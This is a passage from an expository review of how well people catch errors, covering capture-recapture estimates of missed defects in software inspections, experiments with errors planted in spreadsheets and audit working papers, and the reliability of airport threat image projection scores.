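Shared AI reviews also complicate capture-recapture, the subject of the next section. Two developers who start from the same AI review will report many of the same issues for that reason alone. Their overlap would suggest that few bugs remain, even though neither had looked far beyond the AI's list.

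### Code that an AI wrote

People wrote Tufano's programs, but developers now also review code written by language models. Few controlled experiments from 2025 or 2026 appear to measure how many known faults developers catch in such code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) comes close: it tracked developers' eyes as they reviewed proposed changes, with some of the code labelled as LLM-generated and some not, and faults planted in both. Counting the faults that developers caught could have tested for automation bias, but the researchers chose not to measure detection and told participants that their performance would not be assessed.

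Studies inside companies tend to measure things other than the share of bugs that reviewers catch. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, tried two AI review tools and generally preferred the one that offered its review upfront. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found that developers acted on 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments, while the average time to close a proposed change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. The 73.8% figure suggests that most comments were useful, but it doesn't account for faults that both the AI and the developers missed, because nobody had a list of them.

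Detection rates measured on human-written code may not apply to AI-written code either. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java. The AI-written code was simpler and more repetitive and had fewer maintainability problems, but it contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities. Its simplicity might make faults easier to spot, but most developers in Braz's 2022 study missed vulnerabilities when nobody had told them to think about security.

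## Estimating missed defects in software inspection

In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM proposed a way to estimate how many bugs remain in a program after testing. As *Software Quality* explains, one member of the test team plants a known number of bugs, and the others then find as many bugs as they can. Suppose they find 12 of 20 planted bugs, along with 30 native ones. They have caught 60% of the planted bugs. If they also caught 60% of the native bugs, the program originally contained

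30 × 20 / 12 = 50

native bugs, and 20 of them are still there.

Planted bugs give an accurate estimate of missed defects only if they are as easy to find as native ones. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, cite an objection by Musa and colleagues that realistic bugs are difficult to plant and that testers find the planted ones much more easily. When planted bugs are easier to find, the method underestimates how many native bugs remain. Suppose testers find 60% of the planted bugs and 30 native bugs. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the program had about 50 native bugs and 20 remain. If testers are twice as likely to find a planted bug as a native one, they found only 30% of the native bugs, so the program had about 100 and 70 remain.

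Soon after Mills's work, S. L. Basin used a second tester instead of planted bugs. The bugs the first tester finds serve as the seeds, and the share of them that the second tester also finds gives the second tester's detection rate. Because these bugs are real, nobody has to invent realistic ones.

### Two reviewers and no seeds

Researchers have mostly studied this idea in software inspection, where several people separately check a program, a design or a list of requirements for errors, called defects, and then usually meet to combine their findings. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, cite a literature review which found that inspections catch an average of 57% of the defects in code and design documents. A team that has found 25 defects needs to estimate the total number of defects to compare itself with that average.

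Capture-recapture gets its name from how biologists estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark them, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half the second batch has marks, the biologists probably marked about half the population the first time. In an inspection, each reviewer's list of defects is one catch.

Suppose reviewer A finds 20 defects, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 defects are on both lists. B found 10 of A's 20 defects, or 50%. If B also found 50% of all the defects in the document, B's 15 are half of the total, so the document has 30 defects.

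The general formula follows from the same reasoning. Let N be the unknown total and let pA and pB be the two detection rates. On average, A finds N × pA defects and B finds N × pB. If the two work independently, the number they have in common is on average N × pA × pB. Multiplying A's count by B's and dividing by the overlap cancels both detection rates and leaves N:

N = (A's count × B's count) / overlap = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

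Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different defects, so they missed about five.

| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A found it | 10 | 10 |
| A missed it | 5 | 5 (estimated) |

The overlap also gives each reviewer's detection rate. A found 10 of B's 15 defects, or 67%, and B found 10 of A's 20, or 50%. If the assumptions hold, a manager could compare the two reviewers without planting any defects.

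With lists this short, a small change in the overlap has a large effect on the estimate. If the reviewers had nine defects in common instead of ten, the estimated total would be 33.3. With eleven in common, it would be 27.3. The estimate rises more when the overlap is one too low than it falls when the overlap is one too high, so chance tends to raise it on average. If the lists have nothing in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer.

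Chapman proposed a correction in 1951 that deals with both problems. It adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one at the end:

N = (20 + 1) × (15 + 1) / (10 + 1) − 1 ≈ 29.5

Chapman's correction hardly matters here, but it does matter when the overlap is close to zero. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections of documents whose defects were all hard to find. In one set of 1,000 simulations, the uncorrected formula produced no estimate 977 times. Chapman's version always produces one, but an estimate based on no overlap is little more than a guess.

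### When the overlap misleads

If a document has 20 easy defects and 20 hard ones, two reviewers might both find all the easy ones and none of the hard ones. Their lists would be identical, so the estimated total would be 20 × 20 / 20 = 20. Each reviewer would appear to have caught every defect, despite having caught only half. Chapman's correction also gives 20.

Reviewer A's findings serve as seeds for measuring reviewer B, but most of the defects A noticed will be easy ones, so B's success on them is weak evidence of how B does on the rest. Mills's method fails in the same way when the seeds are too easy.

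The problem remains even when reviewers sometimes find hard defects. One of El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations had two reviewers and 30 defects. Each reviewer had a 72% chance of finding each of the ten easy defects and an 8% chance of finding each of the 20 hard ones. On average, each reviewer would find about nine defects, and about five of these would be found by both. Judging by this overlap, each would appear to detect around 60% of the defects, when the true figure is 29%. Chapman's formula typically put the total at 14. Since the pair would find about 12 different defects, they would appear to have missed two when they had actually missed 18.

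The same kind of error occurs when reviewers help each other. If A tells B about a defect, both list it, and the estimated total falls. A shared AI review has the same effect on a larger scale, as described in the previous section.

The estimate can also be too high. If A concentrates on security and B on usability, their lists may overlap little even if together they have found nearly everything. Clerical mistakes can also inflate the estimate, because a defect may show up in several places in a requirements document and two reviewers may describe it so differently that it is counted as two. In the data that Briand and colleagues used, two people checked all the lists and merged such duplicates. False alarms usually inflate the estimate too, because a mistaken report tends to appear on only one list, like a defect that the other reviewer missed.

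### Models that allow for differences

Biologists have developed versions of capture-recapture that relax some of these assumptions. They noticed that small mammals stay at home in the rain, so some trapping days yield more than others, and that old animals move around less, so some animals are harder to catch. In an inspection, reviewers differ in ability as trapping days differ in weather, and defects differ in difficulty as animals differ in age. This gives four models:

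| Model | Can reviewers differ in ability? | Can defects differ in difficulty? |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | No | No |
| Mt | Yes | No |
| Mh | No | Yes |
| Mth | Yes | Yes |

The t stands for time, referring to the trapping days, and the h stands for heterogeneity. The two-reviewer formula uses the Mt model, which allows reviewer A to be better at finding defects than reviewer B but assumes that every defect is equally easy to find.

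Model Mth looks the most realistic. It multiplies a rating for the reviewer by a rating for the defect, so a reviewer rated 0.8 has a 40% chance of finding a defect rated 0.5. But even this model assumes that a better reviewer is better at finding every kind of defect, so it doesn't account for specialists. It also has more unknowns to estimate from the little data that inspections produce.

Each model needs an estimator, a formula for estimating the total number of defects from the reviewers' lists. The best-known estimator for Mh is the jackknife, which Burnham and Overton published in 1978. It uses the number of defects each reviewer added to the team's findings to estimate how many new defects additional reviewers would find.

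Suppose four reviewers find 25 different defects, and only one person found each of eight of these. If one reviewer had stayed at home, the team would have lost the defects that only that person found. On average that is 8 / 4 = 2 defects, so three reviewers would typically have found 23. The jackknife assumes that the number of missed defects falls in proportion as the team grows. The only total that fits is 31, because three reviewers would then miss eight and four would miss six, and 3 × 8 equals 4 × 6. For k reviewers, the simplest version of the formula is:

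N = defects found + (defects that only one reviewer found) × (k − 1) / k

Here that is 25 + 8 × 3/4 = 31. More complex versions also use the number of defects that exactly two or three reviewers found.

The formula does not require knowing how difficult any defect is, but it still misses the 20 hard defects. If all the reviewers find the same 20 easy ones, no defect is on only one list, and the jackknife estimate is also 20. No estimator can detect a defect that none of the reviewers could have found, because the lists contain no evidence of it.

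Another weakness of the jackknife is that, with only two reviewers, its estimate can never be more than one and a half times the number of defects they found. The formula takes that number and adds half the number of defects that are on only one reviewer's list, which is at most all of them. If the reviewers missed more than a third of the defects, the estimate is therefore certain to be too low.

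### Tests against a known total

Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs introduced capture-recapture to software inspection in 1992. Their inspectors searched design documents separately before meeting, and the researchers applied model Mt to the inspectors' lists of defects. Nobody knew how many defects the documents had, so the researchers asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors said they did. This is weak evidence, because inspectors who have all missed the hard defects will also think that few remain.

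A year later, Vander Wiel and Votta simulated inspections, which let them set the true number of defects. They found that Mt generally underestimated this number, but they still preferred it to the jackknife, which sometimes greatly overestimated it. Mt did better when they first grouped defects of similar difficulty.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, tested the method by having people read a text with 38 planted spelling and grammar mistakes, so the true total was known. Without any correction, the estimate was too low. The researchers then split the errors into two groups, estimated each group separately and added the results. When they separated the errors that more than 40% of the readers had found from the rest, the total was closer but still too low. When they instead separated the errors that only one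 reader had found, it was too high. The correction therefore depends on how the errors are divided, which the researchers decided from past experience.

Briand and colleagues tested all four models on real software documents. They used data from two experiments at NASA in 1994 and 1995, which had usable results from 12 and 13 professionals. Two of the documents described ground-support software for satellites, and two were teaching examples about a cash machine and a parking garage. The documents were 16 to 27 pages long, and each had between 15 and 29 known defects. The defects were real mistakes that people had found while writing the documents or during later development, and the experimenters had put them back.

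Six to eight people had read each version of a document on their own. This allowed the researchers to form every possible team of two, three or more from the existing lists. Six readers, for example, make 20 different teams of three. For each team, they compared the estimated number of defects with the known number. The table gives the median error for small teams:

| Estimator | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
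|---|---|---|
| M0 | −36% | −28% |
| Mt | −45% | −34% |
| Jackknife (Mh) | −52% | −28% |

For a document with 29 defects, an error of −45% means an estimate of 16. The real shortfall could be larger, because the documents may have contained other defects that nobody noticed. With two inspectors, the crudest model did best, and allowing for differences made the estimates worse.

Briand and colleagues considered a typical error of more than 20% too large for practical use, and concluded that teams of fewer than four should not rely on these methods unless they have shown that the methods work in their own setting. With four or more inspectors, the estimators that allow for some defects being harder to find than others were typically off by 5% to 16%. Allowing for differences in inspectors' ability added little accuracy, perhaps because the NASA inspectors were all experienced. The researchers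 recommended the jackknife. Some other estimators were just as accurate on average but occasionally produced very large errors, including one estimate, with three inspectors, that was 15 times the true number. The researchers did not find the severe overestimates that Vander Wiel and Votta had reported for the jackknife.

A small team whose estimates usually come out at half the true number could double them to correct for the bias, but that would also double their random error. Briand and colleagues tried this kind of correction, using the typical error on the other documents to adjust the estimate for each one. For the jackknife with two inspectors, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) became 3.7 times as large. Estimates that had been reasonable became much too high, and those that had been very low were still too low.

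*A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998) describes a graphical alternative by Wohlin and Runeson, who ordered the defects by how many inspectors found each one, from most to fewest. They then fitted a falling curve to the counts and extended it to the point where the expected number of finders drops below one half. The position of that point is the estimated total number of defects. This method is easy to explain to a project manager, but it works badly when every defect on the list was found by several inspectors, because the curve then falls slowly. Briand's team proposed rules for choosing between this method and capture-recapture. The combination was about as accurate as either method alone and avoided the extreme errors.

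### Deciding whether to inspect again

A team usually needs to know only whether to inspect a document again or pass it on, and it can often decide this correctly without an exact count of the remaining defects. Suppose a team has found 20 of a document's 30 defects, and it reinspects whenever it has caught less than 57%. If it underestimates the total by 20%, at 24, it believes it has caught 83% of the defects instead of 67%. Both figures are above 57%, so the team still makes the right decision and passes the document.

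El-Emam and Laitenberger therefore judged the estimators by how often they led to the right decision. They simulated two-person inspections in 48 conditions, varying the reviewers' ability, the difficulty of the defects and the mix of easy and hard ones. For each condition, they simulated 1,000 inspections of a document with 30 defects. They used two thresholds for reinspection, 57% and 70%, and compared the results with never reinspecting, which is what most companies do.

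The jackknife was useless at the lower threshold. Its estimate for two reviewers can't exceed one and a half times the number of defects found, so it always implies that they caught at least two thirds of the total. It therefore never indicated a need for another inspection, and its results were the same as never reinspecting in all 48 conditions.

Chapman's formula performed best. In 39 of the 48 conditions at the 57% threshold, it led to the right decision more often than never reinspecting did. El-Emam and Laitenberger concluded that it is a reasonable choice for two inspectors. This conclusion seems to contradict the NASA results.

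But never reinspecting is an easy policy to beat when the reviewers are weak. In one condition, the two reviewers almost always caught less than 57% of the defects, so never reinspecting was right only 0.1% of the time. Chapman's formula was right 62% of the time, but always reinspecting would have been right 99.9% of the time. The formula was right more than 70% of the time in only eight conditions, and never reinspecting did at least as well in all eight. In the example with 10 easy and 20 hard defects, the document nearly always needed another inspection, and the formula made the right decision in only 2% of cases. El-Emam and Laitenberger call the results "not fully satisfying".

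The alternative is to ask the inspectors how much they think they found. El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, found that decisions based on such guesses were better than never reinspecting. The median error was zero, although this only means that the guesses were too high about as often as too low. By contrast, the professionals in Basili and Selby's study thought they had found 75% of the faults when they had found half. It would be risky to rely on inspectors' guesses without first comparing them with a known total.

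### Disputes over the best estimator

Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) reviewed the literature in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* and found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife estimator.

*The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008) reports instead that sample coverage estimators did better than the jackknife. It uses data from 73 inspectors, far more than the six to eight who read each NASA document, and tests some estimators that biologists had used but software researchers had not.

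These estimators start with the share of all reports that concern a defect only one person found. Suppose the four reviewers from the earlier example made 60 reports about their 25 defects, and eight of those reports described defects nobody else found. Then 8 / 60, or 13%, is roughly the chance that the next report from a similar reviewer would describe a new defect. Dividing the 25 known defects by the remaining 87% gives a first estimate of about 29 defects. The estimators then add an amount for differences in difficulty, because the reviewers are more likely to have missed hard defects.

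Saxena's master's thesis, *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors* (2012), also found that sample coverage estimators needed the fewest inspectors. This is not an independent confirmation, because Gursimran Walia, who supervised the thesis, had worked on the same question before. The best estimator for a large group of inspectors may not be the best for a team of four.

Capture-recapture estimates also require a minimum number of defects, which *The Effect of the Number of Defects on Estimates Produced by Capture-Recapture* (2008) puts at between 10 and 23, depending on the estimator. A short contract or a small code change may well have fewer.

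### Defects that nobody put there

Most of these tests used documents whose defects the researchers already knew. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, tested how the method does in ordinary development, using requirements documents that students had written for a final-year project and then built the software from. Inspectors went through the documents twice. The estimates were too low after the first inspection and too high after the second, but Walia and Carver still found them useful for deciding whether to inspect again.

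Accuracy is harder to judge in a study like this because nobody can be sure how many native defects there were. Some of the apparent overestimate after the second inspection might be real defects that had not yet been found. However, a team would use the method in this kind of situation, and the underestimate after one inspection agrees with the NASA results.

### How uncertain the estimate is

Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 29.5 defects for reviewers A and B. The usual standard error of this estimate, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is about 3.4. The simplest 95% confidence interval is therefore 29.5 ± 6.7, or about 23 to 36. But the reviewers have already found 25 defects, so the total can't be as low as 23.

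A better interval concentrates on the missed defects, whose number can't be negative. It assumes that the estimate of this number follows a log-normal distribution, which has no values below zero and a long tail of high ones. With M for the estimated number of missed defects and s for the standard error, one divides and multiplies M by:

C = exp(1.96 × √ln(1 + s²/M²))

Here M is about 4.5 and C is about 3.7. Dividing M by C gives a lower limit of 1.2 missed defects, and multiplying them gives an upper limit of 16.8, so the total lies between about 26 and 42. Many teams would release a document with one missed defect but start again if there were 17.

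Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, were the first to test log-normal intervals on data from software inspections. They also repeated an earlier comparison of estimators and confirmed its conclusions. They argue that researchers should report intervals, because most had published only a single number, and they examine when the intervals can be trusted. But the intervals account only for chance. In the example with 20 easy and 20 hard defects, the two lists were identical, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 20 to 20, although the true total is 40.

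### What the method is good for

The evidence supports using capture-recapture as a reason to inspect a document again. If two reviewers read it separately and their lists of defects barely overlap, at least one of them has probably missed a lot, and another inspection is worthwhile. The main exceptions are when the reviewers looked for different things or their lists are full of false alarms. A team can check for both by talking to the reviewers and going through the lists.

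A large overlap is much less informative. It may mean that few defects remain, or that the reviewers found only the easy ones. Since most of the errors in the tests were underestimates, a low estimate is a poor reason to stop inspecting. Planting a few subtle defects could help tell these cases apart, because if both reviewers miss all of them, their agreement on the rest is weak evidence that few remain. An employer could also compare reviewers' lists when a second person reviews drafts that someone has already approved.

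Some companies tried the method. El-Emam and Laitenberger mention telecommunications projects as well as the work at Bell Labs, and a German insurance company used the graphical version. In *Estimating the number of components with defects*, Stringfellow, Andrews and colleagues used capture-recapture alongside other methods to help decide whether software was ready for release. They reported that the methods worked quite well. But in 2004 Ahrefors and colleagues were still asking for more experience from practice. Researchers published on capture-recapture in software inspection until at least 2017, and it is unclear whether any development team has used it for this purpose since 2020.

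Estimating missed defects from the overlap between reviewers' lists does not suit everyday code review well. Often only one person reviews a change, so there is no overlap to measure. When there are several reviewers, they can usually read each other's comments, so their lists aren't independent. A team could now get four or more separate lists cheaply by running several AI reviewers, but if the systems tend to miss the same errors, which a later section examines, the estimate will be too low.

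## Errors planted in spreadsheets and audit files

Companies do much of their financial work in spreadsheets. *Compliance–Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2006) cites several surveys, which all found that at least 80% of firms used them in financial reporting. A spreadsheet is a kind of program, since every formula takes values from other cells and passes on a result. But a faulty formula usually produces a wrong number that looks like any other, rather than a crash.

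*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) describes three kinds of mistake that lead to a wrong result. Mechanical errors are slips, such as mistyping a number or pointing a formula at the wrong cell. Logic errors are wrong methods of calculation, such as multiplying a yearly figure by four as if it were quarterly. Omissions leave out something that belongs in the calculation, such as one of a company's main costs.

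Outside auditors record their tests of a company's accounts, and their conclusions, in working papers, which more senior colleagues review. Experimenters plant two kinds of error in these papers. A mechanical error is clerical, such as a total that doesn't add up or an amount that doesn't match the invoice. A conceptual error is a mistake of judgement, such as concluding that customers will pay what they owe when the file shows that several have stopped paying.

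### Searching alone

In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (1993), Galletta, Abraham and colleagues gave 30 certified public accountants (CPAs) and 30 MBA students six small spreadsheets, each with up to two planted errors. On average, participants found about 55% of the errors, which the researchers describe as "simple, conspicuous". The CPAs were better at finding accounting errors, though Panko notes that their overall lead was small. Experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than novices but found no more of the faulty formulas.

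Yet volunteers looking for these errors missed almost half of them. Some volunteers may have skipped cells, but the spreadsheets were so small that it seems more likely the errors were harder to notice than the researchers thought. Someone who plants an error knows where it is, so they can't easily judge how visible it is to others. It would be safer to test each planted error first on a few people who have certainly read the passage containing it.

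A second experiment tested whether the layout matters. Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996), in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, asked 113 MBA students to find eight errors planted in a one-page spreadsheet. Four groups read it on paper or on a screen, with or without the formulas shown. A fifth group got a printout with each formula in small type under its result. The students found about half the errors. Those with paper found more than those with a screen, but took longer.

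Seeing the formulas made no discernible difference. The students may have ignored them, or the errors may have been visible in the numbers alone. With only about 23 students per group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. The special printout didn't help students find errors either, although it appeared to reduce false alarms.

### Combining three people's findings

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and gave it to 60 undergraduates studying information systems. Each student first inspected it alone for a required 45 minutes. The students then met in 20 groups of three to inspect it again. Students working alone found 63% of the errors, and the groups reported 83%.

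When the groups met, they reported only errors that a member had already found alone, and one group left out an error that a member had found. An employer could apparently get the same gain by merging three people's lists without a meeting.

Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, planted 42 errors in a workbook of payroll, office expenses and cost projections, which 34 accounting and finance students worked on individually. They then combined the individual results into every possible group of three students and counted the errors that at least one member had corrected. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, reports a similar comparison from a 1997 experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono, who planted errors in program code.

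| Experiment | One person | Three people | Three people, if all errors were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panko, spreadsheet | 63% | 83% | 95% |
| Bishop and McDaid, spreadsheet | 58% | 81% | 93% |
| Johnson and Tjahjono, program code | 23% | 44% | 54% |

Like the earlier estimate for pairs of journal reviewers, the last column assumes that the three people work independently. The actual groups did worse than the column's estimates in all three experiments, most likely because some errors are hard for everyone to find.

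Suppose that a spreadsheet contains five easy errors and three hard ones, and that any one person has a 90% chance of finding each easy error and a 20% chance of finding each hard one. One person would find 64% of the errors on average, and three people would find 81%, which is close to Panko's result. The second and third people add little on the easy errors, because the first has usually found them already, but they raise the chance of finding each hard one from 20% to 49%. Panko likewise found that the gain came mainly from the errors hardest to detect.

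### Looking at the right cell

Bishop and McDaid also recruited 13 professionals, most of them accountants. The professionals corrected 72% of the planted errors, compared with 58% for the students, and took less time. They led by the most on errors in formulas (79% against 63%) and breaches of company rules (85% against 65%), such as overtime pay for someone not entitled to it.

The result for formulas seems to contradict the 1993 experiment, in which spreadsheet experts did no better than novices, but Bishop and McDaid point out that the earlier participants had rated their own expertise. Bishop and McDaid's comparison also has weaknesses. It includes only 13 professionals, who had no time limit, while the students had a single class period.

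Bishop and McDaid's professionals corrected 17% of the four clerical errors, such as misspellings, and the students corrected 11%. Most of the professionals considered such mistakes irrelevant. In an earlier experiment with a very similar workbook, Howe and Simkin had told students that it might contain spelling mistakes, and they found 66% of the clerical errors. As with security flaws in code, the detection rate depended on what people thought they were supposed to look for.

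The researchers also recorded which cells each person selected and for how long. People who inspected more cells corrected more errors, with a correlation of about 0.8. Part of this correlation is automatic, because changing a cell counted as inspecting it. Still, it suggests that some people missed errors because they never looked at the cells containing them.

Other reviewers missed an error in a cell they had looked at. One formula was set to flag overspending above 7,000, although the instructions gave the limit as 70,000. Nearly all the professionals visited this cell exactly twice, but only 38% corrected it. Those who did spent an average of 14 seconds there on the first visit, only slightly longer than those who didn't. More of the students, 58%, corrected it, perhaps because the professionals understood the formula at a glance and didn't check the number in it.

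Another formula took its figure from the wrong cell and multiplied it by four, although the correct cell already held a yearly total. Of the 13 professionals, five fixed both faults, and six changed the formula but left it wrong, most of them by correcting the cell reference and keeping the multiplication. The detection rate is 85% if it counts everyone who noticed a problem and 38% if it counts only correct repairs. The first rate is more relevant when the reviewer returns the file to its author, and the second when the reviewer fixes the figures and signs.

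### The choice of errors

A 2004 experiment by Warren Anderson, reported in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, produced a much lower average. His 65 participants, who had used spreadsheets for an average of nearly seven years, found 37% of the 15 planted errors. Detection rates for individual errors ranged from 2% to 58%. More than half the participants noticed when a formula left out a variable or added up the wrong range of cells. Only 15% noticed a number stored as text, and 2% noticed a year-2000 date problem.

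Seven of the 15 errors had detection rates above 50%. If Anderson had planted only those seven, the average would have been 55%, the same as in the 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues. An average detection rate for spreadsheets therefore means little without a list of the planted errors.

Aurigemma and Panko used the 97 native errors mentioned in the first section, which students had made while building spreadsheets from a written description of a company's finances. Other students each checked one spreadsheet after being told that it might contain errors. They found 56% of the errors, which is similar to the rates for planted errors. They caught 69% of the errors where the builder had entered something incorrectly, but only 48% of those where the builder had planned the wrong calculation.

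Software, by contrast, did far worse on native errors than on planted ones. In two earlier studies with planted errors, average scores for automated checking tools ranged from 27% for Anderson's 11 tools to 84% for the best single program. Aurigemma and Panko tried two tools on the native errors, and these usefully flagged about one in 200. The two tools were not the ones that had scored best on planted errors, and the researchers tested only their ability to flag suspicious cells. But the gap is so large that the choice of planted errors probably explains some of it. The earlier studies had mostly planted the kinds of error that such tools look for, whereas 84% of the native errors were planning mistakes, which may leave no visible trace in the formula.

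### Juniors, seniors and managers

An audit file usually passes through several reviewers of increasing rank. *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance* (Harding and Trotman, 1999) compared the two lowest ranks, staff auditors and seniors, on a made-up set of working papers. The seniors identified conceptual errors more accurately, but the staff auditors did better on mechanical ones. Pairs with one auditor of each rank outperformed pairs of seniors and pairs of staff auditors.

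Ramsay had found the same difference one level up in 1994, when he compared seniors with their managers. The managers were better at finding conceptual errors, and the seniors were better at finding mechanical ones. The two experiments suggest that auditors pay more attention to judgements and less to figures as they are promoted. Managers can presumably still check a total, but they may not be looking for that kind of mistake.

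A second reviewer therefore adds most by looking for different errors from the first. That doesn't mean each reviewer should look for only one kind. *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review* (Bamber and Ramsay, 1997) reports that the auditing literature advised seniors to concentrate on mechanical errors and managers on conceptual ones. Surveys suggested that in practice both often reviewed everything. *Workpaper Reviews*, an article for accountants by the same two researchers, reports that specialised reviews did not improve efficiency.

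An invented example shows how specialising can lead reviewers to miss more errors. Suppose a junior catches 60% of mechanical errors and 30% of conceptual ones, while a senior catches 40% and 60%. Where both check the same errors, the figures in the table are based on the assumption that they work independently.

| Division of work | Mechanical errors caught | Conceptual errors caught |
|---|---|---|
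| Both check everything | 76% | 72% |
| Senior leaves the figures to the junior | 60% | 72% |
| Each checks only one kind | 60% | 60% |

Specialising might help each person catch more of their own kind of error, but the junior alone would have to catch 76% of the mechanical errors, instead of 60%, to match the two of them together.

### Reviewing in sequence

The calculation for two people who both check everything assumes independence, but the second reviewer in a chain usually knows that someone has already checked the file. *Error Detection by Industry‐Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review* (Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, 2002) tested how much this matters by comparing real teams of a senior and a manager with nominal teams, whose members worked alone and whose findings the researchers combined afterwards.

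When the auditors worked on an industry they specialised in, the nominal teams caught more mechanical errors than the real teams, but not more conceptual errors. So the managers in real teams still contributed their judgement, but the teams missed some mechanical errors that their members would have caught separately, probably because the managers relied on the seniors to check the figures.

The auditors were not effective at detecting errors outside their specialism, and the real teams did worse than the nominal ones on both kinds of error. Review by a more senior person is therefore a weak safeguard if that person doesn't know the industry. The junior's knowledge matters too, because the senior may rely on a junior's check that missed most of the errors.

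A senior also cannot safely rely on a junior's confidence. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found that reviewers of working papers were overconfident in their judgements about errors. Overconfidence did not differ between staff auditors and seniors, or between mechanical and conceptual errors. The students in Panko's experiment were also overconfident when they worked alone.

Directors and finance officers are often the last people to approve a company's accounts. None of the experiments above tested them, and all took place before AI could prepare a set of figures. But anyone who reviews last faces the same statistical problem: earlier reviewers have already removed most of the easy errors.

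In the earlier example of five easy errors and three hard ones, a reviewer who catches 90% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones finds 64% of the errors in a file no one has reviewed. If a junior with that ability has already corrected the errors they found, on average 0.5 easy errors and 2.4 hard ones remain. A senior with the same ability will catch about 0.9 of these 2.9 errors, or 32%, and so appears to be only half as good as the junior.

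A test of a review chain measures different things depending on when the investigator plants the errors. Errors planted before the junior starts can measure the whole chain, and a record of who reported each one shows how much the senior added. But they reveal little about how carefully the senior reads, because the junior leaves few of the easy ones to find. Errors planted after the junior has finished test the senior directly. These need to include conceptual errors, because a senior who leaves the figures to the junior could miss every mechanical error and still have examined the conclusions closely.

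## Fictional threat images shown to airport screeners

Nearly all the experiments described so far used test documents, but airports have planted errors in real work for more than 20 years. The system they use, described in the first section, is called threat image projection, or TIP. It adds stored pictures of guns and other prohibited items to X-rays of real bags. Many countries require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The UK government last updated its list of approved image collections, *Threat image projection library software* (2016), in June 2025.

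### From planted image to bag search

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes the system at one European airport. The airport had two types of X-ray machine for cabin baggage, each with a library of about 1,000 images. Each prohibited item had four images showing it from different angles. The software added one of these images, at a random position, to 2.9% of bags. Other airports typically use rates between 1% and 4%.

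Screeners log in with a personal ID, so each response counts towards one person's score. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener must re-examine the bag without the planted image, because the bag could also contain a real threat. If the software had not planted anything, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.

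Besides measuring performance, planted images give screeners feedback on whether they can spot bombs and guns. Real ones are so rare that screeners would otherwise get hardly any. Planted images also make threats less rare, which matters because rare items are easier to miss (discussed in a later section).

### Skill and luck in a screener's score

A screener's score is usually the hit rate, the share of planted images they detect. The software chooses items, bags and positions at random, so one screener may get mostly easy images and another mostly hard ones. To find out how many images it takes for these differences to even out, Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 planted images and the responses of 728 screeners from July 2015 to June 2019.

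Their measure of consistency was reliability, which compares real differences between screeners with the total variation in their scores:

reliability = variance of true hit rates / (variance of true hit rates + variance due to luck)

A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance in scores comes from lasting differences between screeners and 30% from luck. Buser and colleagues cite textbooks that recommend at least 0.7 for comparing groups or as a first indication. For decisions that affect individuals, such as compulsory retraining, the recommended minimum is 0.8, and a figure above 0.9 is ideal.

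Nobody knows the screeners' true hit rates, so the researchers estimated reliability by splitting the data. They paired each screener's planted images in order of time, then randomly assigned one image from each pair to one half of the data and the other image to the other half. They calculated each screener's hit rate in both halves and correlated the two sets of rates. If the rates were pure luck, the correlation would be zero. The researchers repeated the random split 10,000 times and averaged the correlations.

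This correlation is the reliability of a score that uses only half the images. The Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published separately in 1910, converts it into the reliability of a longer test. If r₁ is the reliability of the original test, a test k times as long has a reliability of

r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

The formula follows from how skill and luck add up. In a test k times as long, the difference in total hits between a good and a poor screener is k times as large, so the variance due to skill is k² times as large. Good and bad luck partly cancel out across images, so the variance due to luck is only k times as large. Skill therefore accounts for a larger share of the variance in a longer test.

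Take the earlier study by Hofer and Schwaninger, who compared their cabin-baggage screeners' scores on even and odd days. Over seven months, the correlation was 0.33. Each set of days contains roughly half the images, so k is 2 for the full seven months, and the reliability is

2 × 0.33 / (1 + 0.33) ≈ 0.50

Half the variance in those screeners' scores was due to luck, even after seven months. Hofer and Schwaninger reported only the uncorrected correlation and concluded that the scores were too unreliable to judge individuals. The correction makes the result look better but doesn't change that conclusion.

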